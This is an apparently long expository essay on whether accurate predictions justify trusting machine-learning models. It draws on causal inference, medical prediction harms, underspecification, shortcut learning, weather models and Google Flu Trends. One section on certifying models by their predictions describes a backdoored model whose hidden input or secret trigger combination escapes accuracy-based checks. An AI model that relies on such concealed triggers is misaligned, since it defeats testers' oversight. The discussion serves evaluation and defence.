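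The school's records look the same in both cases. Forty per cent of pupils attend and pass, 10 per cent attend and fail, 10 per cent stay away and pass, and 40 per cent stay away and fail. A program that forecasts results from attendance is right 80 per cent of the time under either model. But if the head makes everyone attend, then

in A, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8, and

in B, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

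The overall pass rate is 50 per cent now, so compulsory attendance adds 30 points in A and nothing in B.

The records do narrow the answer. If compulsion makes no difference to pupils who attend anyway, the 40 per cent who attend and pass will still pass, and the 10 per cent who attend and fail will still fail. The records don't show how the half who don't attend would do if they had to, so the new pass rate could be anywhere between 40 and 90 per cent.

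Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that this is the normal situation. They build on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of questions into three layers:

- what people observe, P(y | x);
- what would happen if someone intervened, P(y | do(x));
- what would have happened in a case that actually went differently, such as whether a pupil who skipped the class and failed would have passed if she had attended.

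Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost every structural causal model, data from one layer do not determine the answers at the layers above. So there is nearly always a rival model that produces exactly the same observations but gives a different answer to some question about an intervention. Here "almost every" means that exceptions exist but have measure zero, so a model with randomly chosen parameters has zero probability of being one.

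The observed association can even run in the opposite direction to the causal effect, as it did for asthma in the pneumonia records. The same paper describes a hypothetical drug that doctors prescribe mostly to people with natural resistance to a disease. In the example's records, 74 per cent of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. Yet 25 per cent would survive if everyone took it, and 40 per cent if nobody did.

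The theorem is about data without added assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the need for assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics as inherent to causal inference. At the school, it would be enough for the head to know that a lottery decided who got a place in the class. In that case, no hidden coin influenced attendance, and 80 per cent is the right forecast for compulsory attendance.

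The head still wouldn't know how the class helps. The causal hierarchy theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on passive records alone, but London's randomised trials would address that problem just as well as an explanation would. The theorem is also not an argument against forecasts that nobody uses to change the outcome, such as forecasts of tomorrow's rainfall.

### Forecasts that harm patients and come true

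Medical forecasts often change the outcome they predict, because doctors use them to choose treatments. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model can make patients worse off in this way and still look accurate afterwards.

In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the best chance of surviving six months. A model trained on its records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping.

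An invented example shows the effect on the model's scores. Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 80 per cent survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without it.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
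|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Accuracy of "slow survives, fast dies" | 70% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

For a model with one yes-or-no feature, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors the model rated likely to survive, and the share of those who died whom it rated likely to die. After the change, the first share rose from 400 of 600 to 400 of 500, and the second from 300 of 400 to 400 of 500. The AUC therefore rose even though 100 more people died.

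The general result applies when the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, the threshold for treatment is fixed, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital then treats the patients with good forecasts and the treatment never harms anyone, the AUC cannot fall after deployment, however good or bad the original model was. But the policy still harms patients whenever it takes away a treatment that was working.

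A useful model can also appear to be failing. Suppose a model marks 500 of 1,000 people as at high risk of a heart attack. Without treatment, 40 per cent of this group would have one, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that cuts their rate to 15 per cent. The drug prevents 125 heart attacks, but the model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56, so a manager who judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it.

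Checking calibration helps more, at least in the radiotherapy case. A model is calibrated if, among patients it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival, 40 per cent survive. Here the model forecast 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 per cent now survive. An auditor would see that something had changed, though sicker patients could have produced the same gap. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that stays calibrated after deployment has either changed no treatments or changed them only where the change made no difference to outcomes. They add that researchers check calibration much less often than measures such as the AUC, and that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses mostly on predictive performance.

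The radiotherapy model has one feature and anyone can read it, so the harm does not come from opacity inside the model. The hospital did not know how tumours respond to treatment. A doctor who knew this could have rejected the policy without testing it. Even without that knowledge, the hospital could have used the test that van Amsterdam and colleagues consider best, which is to give the model to randomly selected doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

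### What an adaptable agent must have learned

The results so far concern what people can work out from data. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what a system must have learned if it keeps performing well when conditions change.

In their theorem, an agent is anything that chooses an action to achieve a goal, including a program that classifies scans. It receives information about its environment, makes a decision and earns a utility, a number measuring how well the decision turned out. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. Someone then intervenes on the environment by fixing a variable, adding a constant to it, or choosing among such changes at random with known probabilities. The agent receives a description of the change but cannot retrain.

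Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, a complete list of the agent's best choices under all such changes is enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the agent's choices are only nearly the best, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small δ its errors grow in proportion to δ. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can choose well under these changes.

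The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches from one choice to another, as the revision class can illustrate. Suppose a program can pay 0.30 for a ticket that returns 1 if a pupil passes, without seeing whether she attended. A tester announces that the school will make her attend with probability p and will otherwise fail her automatically. The ticket is worth 0.8p on average in model A and 0.5p in model B, so an ideal program buys when p is above 0.375 in model A and above 0.6 in model B. The tester raises p until the program starts buying, then divides 0.30 by that value to get the pass rate under compulsory attendance, which is 0.8 in model A and 0.5 in model B. School records alone could not supply this rate, however many there were. If the program might lose up to 0.04 a ticket through bad choices, it could switch anywhere between 0.325 and 0.425 in model A, and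 the tester's estimate would lie between 0.71 and 0.92.

This lends support to the case for causal understanding. Since the records fit A and B equally well, no training method can learn from them alone how to buy correctly in whichever model is true. Richens and Everitt conclude that training a model to work in new conditions contains a hidden problem of causal discovery. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, she must know roughly how the treatment affects their diseases, and so must any program that performs as well as she does.

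But the program can contain this knowledge without any person having it. The theorem guarantees that the agent's choices, taken together, carry the same information as a causal model, but not that anyone could find a causal diagram by looking inside the network. A factory's operators might run an adaptable controller for years and never learn why it worked. When Richens and Everitt write that "there is no robust control without ‘understanding’", they mean that the controller has learned a causal model.

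They suggest that people could extract the causal model from a capable agent, and they tested the idea on 1,000 small simulated environments with two hidden variables each. Extracting one from a working system would require finding out what the system does under an enormous range of interventions, and they leave efficient methods to future work. The plan is also somewhat circular. An engineer can't try all those interventions in practice, and if she already knew that the system chose well under them, she would have much less need of an explanation before deploying it.

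The theorem also assumes more adaptability than most users need. Its agent has to handle interventions on every relevant variable, but a program that only has to handle a change of timetable could manage with far less causal knowledge. The theorem doesn't cover systems that are allowed to retrain either. Lange and Kording mention model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, as a way to get adaptive behaviour without any explicit model of the world.

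Finally, the proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as forecasting and classification, which leaves out most choices of treatment. Richens and Everitt expected they could remove this limit, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, does so.

### A proof about certifying models by their predictions

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (August 2026) argue more directly for explanation in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. They claim that no check on a model's predictions can establish that people should trust it, and that certifying the model also requires evidence about how it reaches its decisions.

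They define a prediction-side certificate as any figure that a tester can compute from inputs, true answers and model outputs on data of the kind used for certification. Examples are accuracy, AUC, calibration and conformal coverage, which is how often a set of candidate answers contains the true one. They prove that two models can match on every such certificate even though one relies on an input that the other ignores, and the model that relies on it is much less accurate in use.

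The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the school's registration form has a box for pupils arriving from abroad, and the box is empty in all 5,000 past records. Let v be 1 if the box is ticked and 0 if not. A reliable model computes a score s(x) and ignores the box, while a compromised model computes

s′(x) = s(x) + W·v(x),

where W is large. Because v is 0 in every record, the two models give identical outputs, and no statistic based on those outputs can tell them apart. A monitor that raised the alarm about the compromised model 5 per cent of the time would do the same for the reliable one.

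Suppose that 30 per cent of next year's pupils come from abroad and that 20 per cent of those from abroad reach a mark of 75. The reliable model is still right for 90 per cent of all pupils. The compromised model forecasts success for every pupil from abroad, so its accuracy falls to 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69 per cent.

The box doesn't have to be empty in every record. In a numerical check, Shakhovska and colleagues let the input vary slightly during certification, and the difference in conformal coverage stayed below 0.005 for standard deviations up to 0.1. A box ticked in 1 per cent of records has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A test on 1,000 pupils would include about ten with the box ticked, too few to change the accuracy by more than one percentage point.

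The theorem is sound, but it assumes that the tester only sees how the model handles data from the original source. Shakhovska and colleagues infer that detecting the fault requires access to the model's structure, such as its weights or internal activity. They add that if a company keeps these secret, nobody outside it can use the information the theorem allows to certify the model against such faults before deployment. A tester who can submit made-up records can more simply tick the box herself and see the forecast jump, as in the stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues describe.

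With 40 boxes on the form, 40 trials would test each box on its own. This method fails if the model reacts only to a particular combination of boxes, because 40 boxes allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a photograph allows far more. An attacker who plants a secret trigger in a model can deliberately choose such a combination. Access to the model's internals could then be very useful, if people knew how to find the trigger there.

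Looking inside a model also requires something to compare it with. The paper's explanation certificate measures how sensitive a model is to each input and how far those sensitivities are from a reference. In the proof, the reliable model supplies the reference, but a real school would have no model it already knew was reliable. An engineer who found a large weight on the box would learn that the forecasts depended on it. As with the asthma rule, she would need outside knowledge to tell whether this was a mistake, because the "compromised" model would be the better one if pupils from abroad usually did very well.

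The theorem doesn't apply after deployment, when ticked boxes begin to arrive and anyone watching the inputs can see them. Shakhovska and colleagues built a monitor that uses only unlabelled inputs. They report that, on a collection of climate texts, its warnings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's errors up to six years later.

### How often the bad case occurs

Shakhovska and colleagues describe their pair of models as an "existence witness" and don't claim that deployed models typically contain such an input. A single example is enough to disprove the idea that good predictions always make a model trustworthy, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether its own model is likely to contain such an input.

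For the factory's pumps, the missing information comes down to two numbers. Let r be the chance that training returns the paint model instead of the bearing model, and q the chance that the paint stops matching the outcome. The paint model loses 40 points of accuracy when that happens, so the expected loss from the tie is

40 × r × q points.

If r is one half and q is 1 per cent, the factory loses 0.2 points on average and may reasonably ignore the problem. If both are one half, it loses 10 points. The definition of underspecification does not determine r or q.

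The causal hierarchy theorem holds for almost all causal models, but that doesn't show how often the problem it describes arises in practice. "Almost all" is relative to every model that mathematics allows, and the problems hospitals and factories face aren't a random sample of those. The theorem also doesn't measure how much models disagree. Two causal models that disagree about an intervention by a thousandth count as different, just as A and B do.

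Simulations have a similar limit. van Amsterdam and colleagues varied the size of the treatment effect and the other quantities in their setting, and found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without any extreme values, which makes the radiotherapy case harder to dismiss as a curiosity. But they chose the ranges themselves, so the share of harmful cases in the simulation is not an estimate of the share in real hospitals. Estimating that share would require records of patient outcomes before and after hospitals adopted such models. For r and q, researchers would have to retrain real models and count how often the copies disagree on data from new places.

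## Controlled experiments on models that score well for the wrong reasons

Some researchers have retrained real models many times to see how much equally accurate copies differ. Others have deliberately changed the data to see what happens to the score. Because they know what they changed, they can usually trace a failure to its cause, which is much harder in a working hospital.

### Fifty copies of one network

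In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues ran each of several production-standard training pipelines many times, changing only an incidental choice such as the random seed. They checked that the resulting models scored alike on held-out data, then gave them all the same stress tests. If the models differed much more on a stress test than on the held-out data, the behaviour being tested depended on the incidental choice.

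For images they used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of a common network, ResNet-50, and 30 copies of a larger one, BiT, which had first learned from a far bigger collection. One stress test used the ordinary test photographs after they had been heavily pixelated, blurred or otherwise degraded. Another, ObjectNet, used new photographs of familiar kinds of object in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

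| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would be about 11 points apart on pixelated photographs and half a point apart on ordinary ones. An engineer could not have used the ordinary scores to pick the copies that did better on pixelated photographs, because the correlation between the two sets of scores was too weak to distinguish from zero. On ObjectNet, the copies had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. Two copies gave different answers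 for 51 per cent of the photographs, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

Chance explains only a small part of the damage, though. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's score by 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4, so all 50 copies shared most of the weakness. Changing the seed also produces only some of the models that would pass the ordinary test, so other equally accurate models might have done better or worse than any of the 50.

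In the second domain, medical imaging, the researchers made ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a clinic using it could have received sound risk estimates from one copy and misleading ones from the other.

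A similar test on photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. For one of four skin types, accuracy varied between copies of the model more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03), but four independent tests have about an 11 per cent chance of producing at least one result that extreme by luck. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

### Hospital markers, single sentences and altered pixels

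The retina experiment shows that the copies differ, but not which features they rely on. Other researchers looked for particular shortcuts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained to detect pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. Networks could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from with almost perfect accuracy.

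Suppose two hypothetical hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 40 per cent of the first hospital's X-rays and 2 per cent of the second's. A model that recognised only the hospital would rate 400 of the 420 pneumonia cases as high risk and 980 of the 1,580 other cases as low risk. Its AUC would be 0.79 on the pooled data but 0.5 within either hospital.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reported a similar problem in models meant to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. The models relied partly on features such as text markers at the edges of the images, and became less accurate at new hospitals. Both sides of the dispute over explanation can cite this study, because testing at another hospital was enough to show that something was wrong, but the researchers needed explanation tools to identify the markers.

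Language models also learned shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A woman is playing the violin" contradicts "Nobody is making music". People who write contradictions for such data sets tend to use words like "nobody", so the second sentence alone gives a clue to the answer. In 2018, two research groups showed that models could often answer correctly after seeing only one sentence of the pair, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*.

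That result shows that the shortcut was available, but a model that sees both sentences may not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this and concluded that models trained on both sentences do take the first one into account. Researchers also found remedies, such as removing examples that could be answered by shortcut, collecting harder ones, and penalising the shortcut during training. Lee and colleagues object that people found the problem by trial and intuition, and argue that trustworthy interpretability methods could find such flaws without hand-made tests, though they admit that current methods often fall short.

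D'Amour and colleagues measured how much chance affects whether a language model uses a shortcut. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times from scratch, then trained each version 20 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, which gave 100 copies. Every copy scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on a standard test. They then tested the copies on HANS, a stress test with pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", which use the same words although the first doesn't imply the second. Copies that relied on shared words did badly, and a copy's rank on the standard test barely correlated with its rank on HANS (0.07). The correlations were higher, at 0.40 and 0.43, between the standard test and tests with spelling errors.

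Another 100 copies had to work out which person a pronoun referred to. They were right between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent of the time, but differed widely in how much they relied on the sex ratio of occupations. The correlation between their preferences and American employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy. A developer who measured this correlation could therefore have chosen a copy that relied less on stereotypes without losing accuracy.

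Adversarial images are the most artificial of these shifts. A researcher calculates a change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice but that makes the network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered training photographs so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on this data still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs. The patterns that changed the first network's answers must therefore have been real regularities in ordinary photographs, although people cannot see them. "The wrong reasons" is an imprecise description here, because such a network relies on features that do predict the answer in ordinary photographs but that an attacker can change at will.

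### Predicting orbits without gravity

In physics, unlike in photography, researchers can state the right reasons for a prediction in advance. In the seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

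They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside the training data. R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.

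In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state, which determines what happens next. To find out what the model had learned, the researchers built 100 small data sets whose answers depended only on this state, trained a copy of the model a little further on each, and examined how the copies filled in the missing answers. A model that worked from the state should give similar answers for orbits with similar states. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

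They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law is

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers applied a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and ran it on the model's force predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)),

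which doesn't contain the distance at all. As a check, they gave the true state to a very simple method that copies the answers of the nearest known cases. From its predictions, the same program recovered Newton's law all five times.

The force predictions probably followed no consistent law. A program that searches for formulas will return something odd whenever it receives poor predictions, so the five formulas are probably not five laws that the model had learned. The comparison also favored the simple method, which received masses and velocities that the transformer had to infer. However, the researchers gave the transformer two known forces from every test system, so only the distance changed within each system, and the transformer still failed.

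Results for the board game Othello were more mixed. A transformer trained on lists of moves predicted a legal next move 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained another type of network, Mamba, first on moves and then on reconstructing the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves, so the networks had apparently kept only the information about the board needed to list those moves. Training on moves still helped with other tasks. After extra training to identify which player had more pieces, the transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that had not first been trained on moves.

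Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models from the first half of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their guesses for the remaining moments were poor. Anyone who multiplied each force by the squared distance would have got the same number every time and could then have worked out the remaining forces. But the test covered only five solar systems, and more capable models have since replaced all three.

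Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the original experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have learned a force that depends on distance.

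They made three changes. They gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers, added noise to the past positions during training so that it would learn to cope with its own small errors, and limited how much of the past it could see. The limit matters because, over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + a(rᵢ)·Δt²,

where rᵢ is its present position, rᵢ₋₁ the one before and a the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to supply the effect of gravity itself. One that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

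In the network given two positions, a probe could read the force from the internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). In the network given a hundred, it read the force less well (about 0.9) but could read the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The network that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who chose the network with the best score would therefore have chosen the one that fitted Kepler's ellipses over the one that represented Newton's force.

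This reply shows that Vafa and colleagues had not found a general limit of transformers, but its test was easier than theirs. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, whereas in the original data the heaviest suns could have ten times the mass of the lightest, and nobody can infer a sun's mass from two positions of a planet. They also needed to know some physics to decide that two positions would be enough. They found the force only with a probe and did not test whether the network uses it. They expect the Newtonian network to perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they describe this as speculation.

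The orbit model worked well enough for anyone who only wanted to predict ordinary orbits, which was the task it was trained for. It failed when people adapted it to a related task, which is how people use foundation models.

### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Forecasters care about cases outside the training data because the most damaging storms are rare. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from a model's training data to test whether it could still predict them. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record doesn't contain one.

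They used FourCastNet, a neural network that learns from a global reconstruction of past weather and forecasts the whole atmosphere in short steps. They prepared five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

- the full data;
- the data without any moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5;
- the data with a quarter of all moments removed at random, but none that contained a strong cyclone, to match the size of the second set;
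- two sets that left out strong cyclones in only one region, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They trained five copies on each set, 25 models in all, and tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023.

Hurricane Lee was a typical case. In 2023, its winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. The models trained on strong storms forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their 255 forecasts reached Category 5 pressure. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3. Sun and colleagues call this the worst kind of error for decision-making, because the forecast gives no sign that it is wrong.

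The pattern held across all 20 storms. When the researchers started these models from a storm that was already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, the models weakened it towards the strengths in that data. But they were about as good as the other models on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones, so an ordinary test score would not have revealed the problem. Models trained on the set with a random quarter removed did well, which rules out the smaller quantity of data as the cause.

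The second training set still contained deep storms outside the tropics, with pressures well below 988 hectopascals, but these did not help with tropical cyclones. Models that lacked strong cyclones from just one region did much better there, apparently because they had learned from the other region. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models without strong local examples did about as well as those with the full data. The researchers' explanation is that heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones in both regions, while temperature contrasts drive the storms further from the equator. A meteorologist who knew this could have guessed which examples would help without looking inside the network.

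Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Well above the surface, the pressure pulling air towards a cyclone's centre should roughly balance the forces pushing it outwards:

g·∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V.

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from it, Z the height at which the air has a given pressure, g the strength of gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones violated this balance, but so did forecasts from the models trained on the full data, which predicted the storms fairly well. Rejecting every model that violated the balance would therefore have ruled out the good models too.

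### How far ordinary accuracy carries over

Many experiments support a more optimistic view, that models which score better on ordinary data also score better on changed data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports this relation across many image models and many kinds of shift. The earlier table fits this pattern, since BiT beat ResNet-50 by 10 points on ordinary photographs, 26 on ObjectNet and 36 on pixelated photographs. Two copies of BiT also disagreed on only about 25 per cent of ObjectNet photographs, half the share for two copies of ResNet-50.

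This is consistent with the finding that ordinary scores failed to identify the best copies of one network. A ten-point lead usually reflects a real difference between two designs, but the copies of ResNet-50 differed by only about a tenth of a point. Accuracy therefore distinguishes weak models from strong ones reasonably well but is a poor guide for choosing between two strong models.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which models with better ordinary scores did worse on shifted data. They suggest that earlier studies missed such cases because of the models those studies compared. One would expect this pattern when a shortcut improves the ordinary score, as surgical ink does in classifying skin lesions.

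Larger models seem to fail less often on these tests, but BiT had more training data as well as more parameters than ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of data and size. BiT's copies also varied more than ResNet-50's on photographs with altered contrast. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models improve, behaviour left to chance may account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

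Recent work on weather shows both tendencies in models that forecasters might use. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several learned models with the leading European model, which calculates the weather from physical equations. Most of the learned models were more accurate on the 2020 data as a whole. But the physical model was more accurate at nearly every forecast length when heat, cold or wind at some place broke the record for that month in the training years. The learned models' errors on these events grew almost in proportion to the margin of the record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme value in their training data.

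Testing models only on cases where the observed value broke a record can unfairly favour those that forecast extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast had exceeded the record, and the physical model again performed better. They also found that the learned models tended to be wrong about the same events, so consulting several of them would protect a forecaster less than if their errors were independent.

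The newer evidence for cyclones is much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three models that produce a range of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast. One of them, FGN, predicted cyclone tracks better than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. The two learned models in operational use had a larger relative advantage near cyclones than globally. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that another model, WeatherNext Cyclones, gained a day or more of lead time over leading operational models in predicting both the track and intensity of storms from 2023 to 2025.

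These results are compatible with the failures if the recent storms mostly resembled storms in the training data. A model can be the best available for cyclones in a normal year and still underestimate one stronger than any on record. The type of model may also matter, because Zhang and colleagues tested only models that make a single forecast, and training usually rewards such models for staying close to the average outcome. They expect models that forecast a range to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because both types learn from the same history, but they did not test this.

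Learned models can still predict some unprecedented events. One such model, GraphCast, predicted Dubai's record rainfall in 2024 well. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Zhang and colleagues suggest, based on this case, that models can forecast a local record if something similar has happened elsewhere. That agrees with the transfer between ocean regions in the FourCastNet experiment.

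### From the laboratory to actual use

The weather studies are unusual because researchers could compare a shift they had made with one that occurred naturally. Forecasts were too close to values seen in training both when strong storms had been removed from the training data and when models faced real record-breaking weather. For most other shortcuts no such comparison exists, so researchers have to combine the laboratory result with a guess about conditions in use. In the factory example, the expected loss depended on r, the chance that training returns the fragile model, and q, the chance that the misleading signal stops working. Retraining 50 copies gives some information about r but none about q, because the researcher causes the shift.

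Researchers also choose how severe the shift is. The image results in the table come from the strongest damage level available, and few users would submit photographs that bad. Laboratory scores also exclude anything people do in response to the shift. For example, a clinic can refuse blurred images, and a forecaster can compare a learned model with a physical one before issuing a warning.

These experiments are also hard to use as evidence that opaque models fail unpredictably, because someone has to think of a failure before building a test for it. The designers of HANS already suspected that models relied on shared words. Sun and colleagues wrote that neural networks should not in general be expected to forecast events outside their training data. They predicted the likely failure without understanding the network's computation, and called it "encouraging and surprising" that the model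 could learn from storms in another ocean. Avantika Gori, who tested two other learned models on recent storms, reaches the same conclusion as London. She says in Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* that systematic evaluation is "critically important" because people can't always see how the models reach their forecasts.

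## The record of deployed systems

Failures of systems in use are a fairer test of whether people can foresee what will go wrong than laboratory failures, which researchers choose to study. To compare these failures, it helps to ask what evidence of accuracy people had beforehand, what went wrong, and whether anyone had named the cause in advance. It also helps to ask whether causal knowledge, inspection of the model, external validation or monitoring would have caught the problem soonest.

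### A flu monitor that followed the official figures

In November 2008, Google began publishing weekly estimates of flu in the United States based on people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, already collected reports from doctors on the share of visits for flu-like illness, but it took one or two weeks to publish them, while Google needed about a day to produce its estimates.

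Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), describe how they built the system, Google Flu Trends. They took the 50 million most common search queries and tested how well each one alone could reproduce the CDC's figures in nine regions. They then pooled the 45 best queries and fitted the formula

logit(I) = α·logit(Q) + ε,

where I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries, α a fitted number and ε the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)). On 42 weeks of data that had played no part in building the model, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

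Google Flu Trends selected its search queries without using any knowledge of flu. Searches about high school basketball came close to being included, because the season coincides with flu season. The model's fit dropped steeply when the engineers tried adding the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared Google's estimates with recorded illness over ten flu seasons. When a new strain caused a pandemic in spring 2009, the model captured only about 3 per cent of the excess illness that the CDC recorded in the first wave. Google revised the model that autumn. In the winter of 2012–13, the revised model overestimated the peak, putting flu-like illness at 10.6 per cent of doctor visits when the CDC's figure was 6.1 per cent.

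In both episodes, the estimates still rose and fell with the official figures, with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.91 in the first wave of 2009 and 0.90 in 2012–13. But correlation ignores scale. If the estimate is E = a + bT, where T is the true figure, the correlation is perfect for any positive b, whether 0.1 or 3. The correlation of 0.97 was therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it looked, even before anything changed.

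Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates, and that a recall of a popular flu remedy could cause a false alert. The first warning fits 2012–13 fairly well, since alarming news coverage is a common explanation for that winter's overestimates. But the estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011, which one panic can't explain. Changes to Google's search engine may also have inflated them. In 2011 it began to suggest additional searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Outsiders could not test this properly because Google never published the 45 queries. Nobody seems to have warned that the system might miss a pandemic because people searched differently in spring.

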